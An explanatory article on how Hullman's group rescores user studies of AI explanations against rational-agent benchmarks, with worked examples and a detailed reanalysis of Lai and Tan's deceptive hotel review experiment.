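# Reanalyses of AI explanation user studies against rational-agent benchmarks

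## How a finished experiment is scored again against a rational agent

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist reads a scan next to a risk score, or a moderator reads a review that a classifier has flagged as fake. The person needs a way to judge when to follow the model, and researchers in explainable AI have built many methods that attach an explanation to each prediction. Some colour the words that influenced the prediction most. Others list how far each feature of the case pushed the prediction up or down, or show a similar past case and its outcome.

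Researchers have run many user studies on whether AI explanations lead to better decisions. Since 2024, a group centered on Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu and Jason Hartline, computer scientists who began this work together at Northwestern University, has rescored the data from several of these studies. The group keeps the participants' original answers but compares their performance with that of a *rational agent*, an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how it relates to the truth, updates by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) and picks the action with the highest expected score.

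Most of the original studies use a simpler test. One group of participants sees the case and the AI's prediction, another group also sees an explanation, and the researchers compare the two groups' accuracy. The difference is often close to zero. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, about half of them with explanations, and found that adding explanations made no significant improvement, as Guo, Ustun and Hullman note in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025).

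Such a null result is hard to interpret. The explanation may have had nothing to add, because the task was nearly hopeless or because people already knew what it would have shown them. Or it may have had plenty to add, and people failed to use it. The first case calls for a different task and the second for a better way of presenting the information, but a difference in accuracy doesn't show which case occurred. Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, complains that studies finding little benefit leave readers guessing whether the explanation was bad or no explanation had much chance of helping with the task.

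Perfect accuracy is not a useful benchmark here because nobody can reach it when the outcome is uncertain. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of people who read a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. If someone takes an umbrella and it doesn't rain, the choice turned out wrong, but it may well have been right given the forecast. Comparing the choice with the best use of the forecast is therefore the way to assess the person's judgement.

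### The task as a decision problem

The method came out of research on charts. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, proposed running every visualisation experiment twice, once with people and once, on paper, with a rational agent facing the same task. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *A rational agent framework for improving visualization experiments*, explains that this was needed because results depend heavily on how researchers set an experiment up, and readers had no good way to tell how large an effect the set-up allowed. The group tried the method on two prize-winning experiments that Hullman had co-written and found problems in both. One problem was a payment scheme that gave participants who understood the task little reason to look at the chart.

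To apply the method, a researcher first restates the study as a decision problem. The *state*, s, is the fact the participant does not know when choosing, such as whether a hotel review is genuine. The *action*, a, is the option the participant picks. The *signal*, v, is everything the participant sees before choosing: the text, the AI's prediction and any explanation. The *score*, u(a, s), is a number for each pair of action and state. Most AI studies give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score is accuracy. The researcher also needs the joint distribution, p(v, s), which is how often each signal and state occur together in the experiment.

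The rational agent knows this distribution. When it sees a signal v, it works out how probable each state now is:

p(s | v) = p(v, s) / p(v)

It then takes the action with the highest expected score under those probabilities. Its average score over all the signals the experiment can produce is the *rational benchmark*:

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) · u(a, s)

Read from the right, the formula averages each action's score over the possible states for a given signal, selects the highest average, and then averages over signals. Nobody with the same signals can score higher than R(V) in expectation, however they reason, so the benchmark does not depend on people reasoning in a Bayesian way.

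The *behavioural loss*, R(V) − B, is how far participants fall short of the benchmark, where B is their actual average score. Hullman and colleagues trace such losses to four kinds of error. People may start with a mistaken idea of how common each outcome is (prior loss), misread the display (receiver loss), draw the wrong conclusion from what they did read (updating loss), or hold sound beliefs and still pick a poor action (optimisation loss). Misunderstanding the task may also contribute to all four. If the experimenters never said how often reviews are fake, or how they would score the answers, participants had to guess at things the rational agent knows for certain. The benchmark is still an upper limit in that case, but the distance to it no longer measures human error alone.

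### Two baselines

A ceiling needs a floor to go with it. The *no-information baseline* is the best expected score from knowing only how common each outcome is:

R(∅) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

If 70% of reviews are genuine, an agent who never reads them calls every one genuine and gets 70% right. The difference between the agent's best score with the information, R(V), and its best score without it, R(∅), is the *value of information*, Δ = R(V) − R(∅). The group reports almost all its other results in units of Δ.

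Wu and colleagues illustrate this with someone who must decide each evening whether to salt a car park. Leaving it bare on a freezing night loses 100 points, salting it on a mild night loses 10, and the other two combinations lose nothing. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each equally likely, so the probability of frost is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%. Salting is the better choice when that probability exceeds 1 in 11 (about 9.1%).

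Without a forecast, the agent knows only the average probability, 7.96%, so it never salts and its expected score is −7.96. With a chart that shows the uncertainty, it salts on the two riskier kinds of night and its expected score rises to −5.69. The value of information is therefore 2.27 points, the most any chart design can add on this task. A chart of the expected low alone adds nothing, because it shows 5°C every time. Wu and colleagues also convert the scores into pay at one dollar per trial plus one cent per point. A rational participant expects 92.0 cents without looking at the chart and 94.3 cents with it, a gain of 2.5%, so participants had little financial reason to look at it.

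If participants score below the floor, their scores alone are no evidence that they got anything useful from the signal, since someone who ignored it and relied only on the base rates would have done better. A score above the floor does show that they got something useful from it.

For studies of how people rely on AI, the no-information floor is rather low. A participant could clear it by copying the AI's answer every time, which is hardly collaboration. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore use a *better-of-two baseline*, the score from always following the AI or always following the unaided human, whichever is higher:

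R₂ = max(average score of the AI alone, average score of the human alone)

Any score above R₂ is *complementary performance*, meaning the human with AI does better than either does alone. The value of information is then R(V) − R₂. The new baseline also changes the unit, so 20% of the value in a reliance reanalysis can't be compared directly with 20% of the value measured from the no-information baseline.

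### The garbling result

Let X stand for the features of the case (the full text of a review, say), Y for the AI's prediction and Z for the explanation. Most explanation methods are functions that take X and Y as inputs and return Z. Guo, Ustun and Hullman, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, prove as their Proposition 1 that such an explanation is worth exactly nothing to a rational agent who already has the other two:

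R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y)

A rational agent who has X and Y gets the same expected score with or without the explanation Z. Having Z cannot lower the score, because the agent can ignore it. It cannot raise the score either, because Z is a function of X and Y, so the agent can compute it unaided. In terms of probabilities, x and y determine z, so p(s | x, y, z) = p(s | x, y). The agent therefore has the same beliefs about the state, and takes the same action, with or without Z.

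The proof rests on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. If one signal can be produced from another without any further knowledge of the state, the original is worth at least as much in every decision problem, however decisions are scored. Economists call the derived signal a *garbling* of the original, even if it is a perfect summary. The published proof treats explanations as deterministic, but the result also holds for explanations with a random element. A heatmap that highlights random words is still a garbling, because the random numbers have no connection with whether the review is fake.

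The result requires that the agent can see everything the model used and knows the joint distribution, including how often the AI is right. If the model uses a laboratory value that the doctor never sees, an explanation could reveal something about that value and so give the doctor new information. Real participants do not know how often the AI is right, so telling them "this model is right 87% of the time" can help them a great deal, even though the rational agent would learn nothing from it.

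A corollary in the same paper extends the zero to AI predictions, which makes it weaker evidence against explanations in particular. When X contains all of the model's inputs, the prediction is a garbling too, so R(X, Y) = R(X) and a rational agent who sees X gains nothing from the AI. If Proposition 1 showed that explanations are useless, the corollary would show the same of AI predictions, which plainly do help people on many tasks.

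The result does establish that any benefit from an explanation must come from human limitations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two kinds of imperfect agent whom an explanation might help. The first perceives the case imprecisely, because reading it properly takes effort. If the link between explanation and truth is easier to grasp than the link between case and truth, the explanation brings this agent closer to what the full case would have shown. The second has accurate beliefs but makes noisy choices. This agent can compare the highlighted features with its own sense of what matters, estimate whether the prediction is right this time, and rely on it accordingly. An explanation can't help in either way if someone has no idea how features or predictions relate to the truth, because they have nothing to check it against. They would need to be told the probability that the prediction is correct.

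If explanations can only help people use information already in the case, then R(X) is also an upper bound on the score of anyone who has the case, the prediction and the explanation. Replacing a heatmap with a list of examples doesn't change that bound. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman therefore treats the bound as a property of the task, and advises against testing explanations on tasks where even an ideal reader would gain little from reading the individual case.

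### Four values of an explanation

Because of Proposition 1, the phrase "the explanation added almost no information" can mislead. Taken literally, as information beyond the case and the prediction, it is true of every explanation of this type, good or bad. Evaluating a particular explanation requires a baseline with less information. The group uses two such baselines, an agent who has not read the case and an agent who knows only what people answered.

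The *theoretical value of explanation*, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that any explanation could add to the no-information baseline by helping people use the case's features. It depends only on the task, so a researcher can compute it before recruiting participants.

The *independent value*, R(Z) − R(∅), is what a rational agent would gain from the explanation alone, without reading the case. For example, two highlighted words might by themselves be evidence that a review is fake. The rest of the theoretical value, R(X) − R(Z), is the part an agent could get only from the case. An explanation with low independent value may still be useful. Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that a general notice of a model's low reliability gives little information about any single case, but may prompt people to fall back on their own knowledge at the right moment.

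*Human-complementary value* starts from people. Let A stand for the answers participants give without the explanation, and hand those answers to the rational agent as if they were a signal. The agent does not take them at face value. It knows how often each answer goes with each state, so if people who say "80% sure it is fake" are right only half the time, it adjusts. Its score, R(A), is the best possible use of people's own answers. The human-complementary value of the explanation is whatever the agent gains when it gets the explanation as well:

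R(A, Z) − R(A)

The reasoning behind this is that any information people use must eventually show up as variation in their decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) set this out for signals of every kind in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. If participants notice the exaggerated praise in fake reviews, their answers will differ between reviews with and without it, and an explanation that highlights the praise will add nothing to those answers. A low human-complementary value can therefore mean either that the signal is uninformative or that people have already used its information. If the signal's independent value is high, people probably had the information already.

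The same formula works for the whole case. R(X) − R(A) measures the information in the case that people's answers leave unused, and so how much more an explanation might help them use. R(X) can be too low a ceiling if people know things that are not in X, as a doctor who has spoken with the patient does. Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose checking for this by adding people's answers to the model's features. If the agent's score rises, so that R(X, A) exceeds R(X), then people have private knowledge and R(X, A) is the proper ceiling.

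Finally, the *behavioural value* is participants' average score with the explanation minus their average score without it, which is what an ordinary user study measures. With random assignment this is a causal effect, though researchers usually need a regression to adjust for things like trial order and differences between participants. It can be negative, and it can also exceed the theoretical value if participants without the explanation score below the no-information baseline and those with it score much higher. Guo, Ustun and Hullman regard exceeding the theoretical value as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling participants the base rate might have helped as much.

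They also work through a medical example in which a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, while not ordering one scores 0.5 either way. From hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate that making full use of the case information raises the score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the no-information baseline. They then test four explanation methods. LIME and SHAP, two standard techniques that score each feature's contribution to a prediction, have less independent value than methods that show the most similar past case. All four fall well short of 0.12, and none adds much to the physicians' decisions. This last result deserves some caution because Guo, Ustun and Hullman inferred the "physicians' decisions" by applying a rule to written radiology reports.

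### A worked example in accuracies

Suppose participants judge whether reviews are genuine or fake, with the AI's prediction on screen, and state how confident they are. Half the reviews are fake. A rational agent who knows only that gets 50% right. The agent gets 65% right with the explanation alone and 90% with the full case. It gets 62% right by making the best use of the participants' answers alone, and 70% with those answers plus the explanation. The participants themselves get 60% right without the explanation and 68% with it. The reanalysis uses the differences between these scores.

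| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value of explanation | 0.90 − 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Independent value of the explanation | 0.65 − 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Obtainable only from the case | 0.90 − 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Human-complementary value of the whole case | 0.90 − 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Human-complementary value of the explanation | 0.70 − 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Behavioural value | 0.68 − 0.60 | 0.08 |
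| Behavioural loss without the explanation | 0.90 − 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Behavioural loss with the explanation | 0.90 − 0.68 | 0.22 |

The explanation is worth 0.15 to an agent who knows nothing else about the case, but only 0.08 to one who already has the participants' answers. So roughly half of its value duplicates what participants had worked out for themselves. Showing it to them raised accuracy by 0.08, which is 20% of the theoretical value. Even with the explanation, they failed to gain 0.22, more than half of the value available from the case.

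The explanation's human-complementary value and its behavioural value are both 0.08, but this match does not show that participants absorbed exactly the new information the explanation carried. They also had the review in front of them, and the highlighting may have led some of them to reread a sentence they had skimmed. A gain from rereading is not limited to 0.08 and could in principle have reached 0.30.

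Wu and colleagues divide the shortfall into *belief loss*, which arises when people's answers fail to distinguish cases that differ, and their version of optimisation loss, which arises when the answers contain the information but people turn it into poor choices. Without the explanation, belief loss here is (0.90 − 0.62) / 0.40 = 70% of the value of information, and optimisation loss is (0.62 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 5%. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from participants getting too little out of the text, rather than misusing what they got. This split is possible only because participants stated their confidence. With yes-or-no answers, evenly divided outcomes and better-than-chance accuracy, the agent could do no better than repeat each answer, and R(A) would equal 0.60.

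Now suppose the same study had produced a null result, with participants at 0.60 in both conditions. We could tell from the benchmarks, but not from the accuracy figures alone, that participants had room to improve and that the explanation contained new information, so they must have failed to use it. On a task where even a rational agent using all the case information could reach only 0.63, the same null result would have been almost inevitable. A researcher could have predicted this from the case data and a small pilot without explanations.

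### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Studies of reliance also raise the question of whether people who do worse than they could with an AI's help follow it too much, too little, or at the wrong moments. Researchers conventionally count accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. Guo and colleagues (2024) object that this grades people on luck. Following an AI that is right nine times in ten is a sound choice even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

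Their alternative treats the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the AI's and the answer the person would have given alone. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. They then introduce one more ideal agent, who sees everything the rational agent sees but has to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. This agent ranks the cases by how much better the AI is likely to do than the human, and follows the AI from the top of the list down until the quota runs out. With R for the rational benchmark, Rᵐ for the score of the agent with the quota, B for participants' score and Δ = R − R₂, the two losses are:

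reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

*Reliance loss* is the part of the behavioural loss that comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the human and the AI disagree on 100 cases with two possible answers, so exactly one of them is right each time. Fifty cases are long reviews, on which the AI is right 90% of the time. The other 50 are short reviews, on which the AI is right 30% of the time and the human 70%. Participants follow the AI on 40 of the long reviews and 20 of the short ones.

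| Who decides | AI followed, long reviews | AI followed, short reviews | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0 | 0 | 5 + 35 = 40 |
| AI alone | 50 | 50 | 45 + 15 = 60 |
| Participants | 40 | 20 | 37 + 27 = 64 |
| Rational agent who must follow the AI 60 times | 50 | 10 | 45 + 31 = 76 |
| Rational agent | 50 | 0 | 45 + 35 = 80 |

Participants judged 37 long reviews correctly, 36 by following the AI (40 × 0.9) and 1 by overruling it (10 × 0.1). They judged 27 short reviews correctly, 6 by following the AI (20 × 0.3) and 21 by overruling it (30 × 0.7). Their total of 64 beats the better-of-two baseline of 60, so they achieved complementary performance. A rational agent would score 80, which makes the value of information 20 correct answers, and participants captured only a fifth of it. A rational agent limited to following the AI 60 times, as participants did, would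 score 76. Reliance loss is therefore (80 − 76) / 20 = 20%, and discrimination loss is (76 − 64) / 20 = 60%.

Participants over-rely on the AI, following it in 60% of disagreements, while the rational agent follows it in 50%. But making them more sceptical in general would address only the smaller problem, worth 4 correct answers. The other 12 depend on telling long reviews from short ones. The conventional count obscures this. Participants accept wrong advice in 4 + 14 = 18 cases and reject correct advice in 9 + 9 = 18, so their errors look balanced. The same count would find 5 instances of over-reliance and 15 of under-reliance in the rational agent, which cannot do any better with this information.

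Cases in which the human and the AI agree drop out of these percentages, because they add the same amount to every score. Dividing by Δ makes losses look very large when either the human or the AI is so much better than the other that combining them gains almost nothing. If participants score below the better-of-two baseline, the two losses add up to more than 100%. The ceiling applies only to people who submit one of the two recommendations. On a question with four options, a participant could reject both and be right, but the framework doesn't account for this. Guo and colleagues (2024) add that, in practice, a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other too.

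### Estimating the ceiling from limited data

Every formula so far treats the joint distribution of signals and states as known. A reanalysis has to estimate it from the study's own data, and using the observed frequencies fails badly when the signals are texts or images. Each review in a dataset, for example, is unique and has a single label, genuine or fake, so each text appears with its label 100% of the time. An agent who treats those frequencies as probabilities is certain of the label once it recognises the text, and would reach perfect accuracy even if someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. This is overfitting, and the overestimated accuracy would inflate both the theoretical value and the behavioural loss.

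The main remedy is *coarsening*, which means putting similar texts into groups, treating each group as a single signal, and estimating how often the reviews in it are fake. Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimate those frequencies on one part of the data and test them on the other. They try various numbers of groups and keep the best-scoring version among those whose score drops by less than 0.01 between the two parts. They group texts only within sets that share a prediction and have similar explanations, so that the explanation remains a garbling of the case. The 2024 reliance paper instead takes the overfitted score as an upper bound on the ceiling and a coarsened score as a lower bound, on the grounds that a rational agent could always group the texts in the same way but could not raise its score by doing so. Guo and colleagues (2025) do not use groups. They train a predictive model to turn signals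 into probabilities and use cross-validation (repeated testing on data held back from training) to limit overfitting. None of these methods recovers the true ceiling. Grouping can hide wording that distinguishes fake reviews from genuine ones, and participants read the original texts. Guo, Ustun and Hullman accept that a coarsened benchmark is therefore not guaranteed to be an upper bound on human scores. If participants score far below a coarsened benchmark, that is fairly good evidence that they left information unused, but a small gap may only mean that the groups were crude.

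## Spotting deceptive hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, with varying amounts of help from a classifier. They concluded that explanations made people more accurate. Hullman's group has since reanalyzed the data twice. In 2024, it found that the classifier was so much better than the participants that the two together could hardly have outperformed the classifier alone. In 2026, it found that the explanations contained a good deal of information that participants were not using, which is compatible with the 2024 finding.

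### The original experiment

The reviews came from an existing research dataset of 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 deceptive ones that crowd workers wrote on request. Lai and Tan trained a linear support vector machine on 80% of them. This type of classifier gives each word a fixed weight for or against "deceptive" and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It correctly classified 87% of the other 320 reviews, which were held out for testing.

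Lai and Tan recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant worked under one of nine conditions and judged 20 of the 320 test reviews, after seeing three practice reviews with the correct answers and answering an attention-check question. Each condition had 80 participants, who gave 1,600 answers in total, or five per review. Participants earned five cents per review plus two cents for each correct answer. Someone who guessed could expect to earn $1.20, and someone who always copied the classifier about $1.35, so participants had a small financial reason to use it.

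The control group saw only the review. Three groups saw an explanation but not the classifier's prediction:

- the ten words with the largest weights, all highlighted in one colour
- the same ten words as a heatmap, with darker shades for heavier weights
- two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one deceptive

The highlighting did not show whether a word counted toward "genuine" or "deceptive", because that would have revealed the classifier's prediction. The remaining five groups saw the predicted label. One group saw only the label, and each of the other four also saw either the two examples, the heatmap, a heatmap of randomly chosen words, or a statement that the machine was right about 87% of the time.

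| Shown with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two examples | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and stated accuracy | 74.6% |
| *Classifier alone* | *87%* |

Without help, people did no better than chance, which is consistent with decades of research on lie detection. Explanations without the label raised accuracy a little, and the gain was statistically significant for both kinds of highlighting but not for the examples. Lai and Tan suspect that the gain depended on the practice reviews. One of those was deceptive and had many highlighted instances of "my", and a participant described looking for the same pattern afterwards.

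Showing the label made a much larger difference, and showing explanations with it increased that difference. Lai and Tan ranked the five label conditions, from worst to best, as label alone, random heatmap, examples, heatmap and stated accuracy. The order was roughly the same for what they call trust, the share of reviews on which the participant's answer matched the classifier's.

Lai and Tan wanted the most improvement in accuracy for the least pressure on the person deciding, rather than the highest accuracy alone. They argue that nobody should fully automate decisions of this sort, since a government, for example, should not have the power to block information automatically. The heatmap did well by that standard, because it brought people close to the accuracy they reached when told that the model was 87% accurate, without their being told this.

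### An AI far better than the people it assists

Guo and colleagues (2024) rescored only the five conditions that showed the AI's label, since people cannot rely on a recommendation they never see. Their framework requires the answer each participant would have given without the AI, but no participant in this experiment judged the same review both with and without it. They therefore modelled the unaided answer as a random draw from the answers people give to that review.

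The better-of-two baseline is about 87%, the score from always following the AI. Even the best group of participants, which was shown the AI's stated accuracy, scored more than 12 percentage points lower. Guo and colleagues found that the rational benchmark was only marginally above this baseline, because the rational agent gained little from the human recommendations. They concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

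Suppose that unaided people are equally accurate on the reviews the classifier gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Lai and Tan's published accuracies then imply that human and classifier disagree on about 49% of reviews, and that the classifier is right in about 86% of those disagreements. An agent who knew only the two answers would always side with the classifier and gain nothing from the human. Guo and colleagues also gave their agent the text of the review, because two yes-or-no answers alone were too little to build a meaningful benchmark from.

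With the text, the agent can try to work out when the classifier is wrong. Even if it did so perfectly, it would gain only on reviews where the classifier is wrong and the human is right, which are about 6.6% of all reviews (0.13 × 0.511). Under this assumption, the value of information is at most 6.6 points and the accuracy ceiling is just under 94%. Participants who saw the heatmap were about 21 points below that ceiling, a behavioural loss of more than 300% in the unit of the 2024 framework.

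Under the same assumption, even an agent who could always tell which of the two answers was right would have to side with the classifier in about 73% of disagreements to match the classifier's own score. Guo and colleagues found that participants relied on the AI too little for complementary performance. Across the explanation conditions, an ideal agent who followed the AI as often as participants did, but in the best possible cases, also scored below the AI alone. To outperform the AI, participants would have had to reject far fewer of its predictions, as well as judge better which ones to reject.

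Participants also chose poorly when to overrule the classifier. The accuracy and trust figures for the heatmap group imply that they overruled it on 21% of reviews and were right in about one in six of those cases. If they had picked those reviews at random, they would have been right 13% of the time.

Not all of this reflects poor reasoning, because the rational agent knows how often the classifier is right and four of the five groups did not. They had at most three practice reviews to judge it by, and a classifier that was right only 60% of the time would get all three right about one time in five. It was also reasonable for participants to doubt that a machine could detect deceptive reviews at all. Lai and Tan themselves advise caution in generalizing the classifier's high accuracy to deception as a whole. Paid writers with the same assignment wrote all the deceptive reviews in the collection,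 whereas a real cheat could copy a genuine review word for word, which no classifier could detect from the text.

Lai and Tan asked whether machine help improves human decisions, and their experiment answers that. They did not set out to show that people and the classifier together could beat the classifier alone. The reanalysis matters more for the argument that people should keep the final say because they will catch the machine's mistakes. On this task, people mostly introduced new mistakes, and no explanation of the classifier's reasoning could have given them much chance of doing otherwise.

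The psychology news site PsyPost describes a gap much like Lai and Tan's in another deception-detection experiment. Participants working with an AI that scored 90% on its own reached 76% accuracy, 14 points below the AI. With a weak AI that scored 54%, they reached 57%, barely better than the AI alone. Researchers who want to study complementary performance therefore usually need an AI that is about as accurate as its users, and a later experiment on product reviews used one for that reason.

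### Stating the accuracy or showing a heatmap

In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues (2024) also found a difference between two conditions that Lai and Tan had treated as nearly equivalent, the heatmap and the stated accuracy. Participants had similar reliance loss (from following the AI too often or too rarely overall) in both conditions, but less discrimination loss (from following it in the wrong cases) with the stated accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy statement gave people information the heatmap lacked about how the AI's recommendations relate to the truth.

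It isn't obvious how that could work, since the number was the same for every review and so couldn't show which predictions were doubtful. It may have changed how much evidence people wanted before they overruled the AI. Someone who thinks the classifier is little better than a coin flip will reject its label on a hunch, but someone who knows it is right 87% of the time might do so only when the review gives a strong reason, which should be right more often than a hunch.

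Lai and Tan report some evidence consistent with this. In all five label conditions, participants agreed with correct predictions more often than with incorrect ones. The difference was significant when participants saw the stated accuracy (p < 0.001) but not when they saw the real heatmap. But participants who saw the stated accuracy also worked fastest, averaging 8.3 minutes compared with about 11 across all conditions, which looks more like copying than careful checking.

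The result is also less secure than a comparison of percentages suggests. If two groups have the same reliance loss, the difference in their discrimination losses is the difference in their accuracies divided by the value of information. The accuracies differ by 2.1 points (74.6% against 72.5%). With 1,600 answers in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points, and somewhat more if each person's 20 answers tend to be similar, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Dividing it by a value of information of 6.6 points or less makes it more than 30% of the whole scale, which makes it look far more impressive than it is. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with coarsened signals, but that check addresses overfitting of the benchmark, not chance variation between groups of participants.

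Even so, the finding weakens the case for preferring the heatmap as the gentler intervention. People who were told truthfully how good the classifier was were at least as accurate as those shown the heatmap, and perhaps a little better at spotting the classifier's mistakes.

### How much the explanations contained

Guo, Ustun and Hullman returned to the same experiment in their 2026 paper, this time measuring from the no-information baseline, which is 50% because half of the reviews are deceptive.

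The researchers first had to recreate the explanations, because the dataset did not include the ones that participants had seen. Following Lai and Tan's description, they found two similar reviews for each case, one with the same predicted label as the case and one with the opposite label. They measured similarity with a standard measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words. For the random heatmap, they drew ten new words. The main text attributes the real heatmap to LIME, the feature-scoring technique, but the appendix describes it as the ten words with the largest classifier weights. With a linear classifier, both methods should pick out much the same words, so the discrepancy probably matters little. The recreation affects only the estimates of how much information the explanations held, because the behavioural values come from the original participants, who saw the original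 explanations.

The examples and the real heatmap each had an estimated independent value of about 40–50% of the theoretical value of explanation. A rational agent who saw only one of these explanations, without the review, would improve on guessing by nearly half as much as an agent who made the best possible use of the text.

Lai and Tan's figures put rough bounds on what this means in accuracy. The review contains everything the classifier used, so a rational agent who reads it must do at least as well as the classifier, which was 87% accurate. The theoretical value is therefore at least 0.37 (0.87 − 0.50) and at most 0.50. An explanation worth 40–50% of that would raise an agent's accuracy from 50% to between 65% and 75%.

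In Lai and Tan's experiment, participants who saw the heatmap without the label did much worse than a rational agent would have done with the highlighted words alone, even though they could also read the whole review. They scored significantly below the 61.9% of the group that saw only the label. They did not know how to use the highlighting because they could not tell whether a word suggested a deceptive or a genuine review, and they had seen only three practice reviews. The rational agent, by contrast, knows exactly how often reviews with similar highlighting turn out to be deceptive. Lai and Tan proposed tutorials that would teach people what the important features mean before the task starts.

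The examples and the real heatmap also held 26–39% of the human-complementary value, the information in the review that participants had not used in their answers. This share is lower than the 40–50% above, so the explanations partly repeated what the answers already reflected. They still contained substantial new information, so a null result on this task would have been hard to attribute to uninformative explanations.

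The result was not null. When participants saw an explanation, their scores rose by the following amounts:

| Explanation | Behavioural value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The real heatmap's gain of 0.10 is between a fifth and just over a quarter of the theoretical value. So the explanations could help, and participants did improve when they saw them. The bottom row makes it doubtful that these results support Lai and Tan's original conclusion, as they appear to.

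These estimates are also imprecise. To estimate the benchmark, Guo, Ustun and Hullman sorted the reviews into groups, trying between 10 and 100 groups. If they used only the 320 reviews that participants had judged, 100 groups would leave about three reviews in each. Frequencies from groups that small are noisy, even with a check against held-out data, so the percentages are better read as "somewhat under half" and "about a third" than as exact figures.

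### The same scores on two scales

The 2024 paper reports almost no room for improvement on this task, while the 2026 paper reports plenty, because they measure improvement from different starting points.

| | 2024 reanalysis | 2026 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a person with the AI beat the AI alone? | How much could explanations help people use the review? |
| Baseline | Always follow the AI: 87% | Guess: 50% |
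| Rational agent chooses between | The AI's answer and the unaided human's | "Genuine" and "deceptive" |
| Room above the baseline | About 7 points at most | 37 to 50 points |
| Participants with label and heatmap (72.5%) | 14.5 points below the baseline | 22.5 points above the baseline |

Participants who saw the label with a heatmap were 72.5% accurate, and the 2026 and 2024 scales both describe this result correctly. On the 2026 scale, they captured between 45% and 61% of the value of the information in the review. On the 2024 scale, they scored below zero, because they would have done better by copying the label and ignoring everything else.

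The 37-point gap between guessing and the AI's accuracy accounts for nearly all of the apparent conflict. The 2026 framework includes those points in the potential value of explanation, because a person who read the review perfectly could gain them unaided, while the 2024 framework treats them as already available, because anybody could gain them by following the AI. The better baseline depends on the purpose. The 2024 baseline suits a website deciding whether to put human moderators between a classifier and its users, because the website could simply use the classifier. A researcher who wants people to get better at reading reviews, perhaps because the law requires a human decision, needs a baseline of what people can do without information.

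A drawback of the 2026 scale for an experiment like this one is that it gives the same credit to people who have learned to recognise deceptive reviews and to people who have only become more willing to accept the AI's label. Because the AI is right 87% of the time on this task and people are right 51% of the time, people who follow the AI more often will usually score higher, and the improvement will look like a benefit of whatever encouraged them to follow it.

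### Why random highlighting helped

A heatmap of random words raised participants' score by 0.07, about two-thirds of the gain from the real heatmap. The choice of words did not depend on the classifier's reasoning or on whether the review was fake. Ten random words from a review might help an agent who saw nothing else, but these participants could read the whole text.

The comparison group had seen the AI's label, so the label cannot account for the "random heatmap" gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman define behavioural value so that both groups see the label and only the explanation differs. Lai and Tan's accuracies agree with this. The heatmap group scored 10.6 points above the group with the label alone and the examples group scored 7.8 points above it, which match the reported 0.10 and 0.08. Measured against the control group, the gains would have been 21.4 and 18.6 points, well outside the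 reported intervals. Lai and Tan also never showed a random heatmap without the label.

The random highlighting must therefore have changed how people used the label, and the trust figures indicate how. Participants' answers matched the classifier's on 73.4% of reviews with the random heatmap and on 78.7% with the real one. Suppose people had decided when to agree with the classifier by tossing a weighted coin, with no sense of when it was right. If f is the share of reviews on which they agree, their accuracy would be:

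0.87 · f + 0.13 · (1 − f) = 0.13 + 0.74 · f

Each additional percentage point of agreement is worth 0.74 points of accuracy, even if the person has no idea what they are doing.

| Shown with the label | Agreement with the classifier | Accuracy if agreement were blind | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heatmap | 73.4% | 67.3% | about 69% |
| Real heatmap | 78.7% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The figure of about 69% is the sum of the 61.9% scored by the group that saw only the label and the behavioural value of 0.07. In both conditions, blind agreement accounts for all but a point or two of the score.

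The same formula applies to the label-only group. If these participants had agreed with the classifier blindly, they would have had to agree on 66% of reviews to reach their 61.9% accuracy. They agreed with correct predictions somewhat more often than with wrong ones, so their true rate of agreement must have been a little lower. The random heatmap therefore raised agreement by at least 7 points, which accounts for more than 5 of the 7 points of accuracy it added. For the real heatmap, greater agreement accounts for at least 9 of the 10.6 points. Participants became more accurate mainly because they deferred to a good classifier more often.

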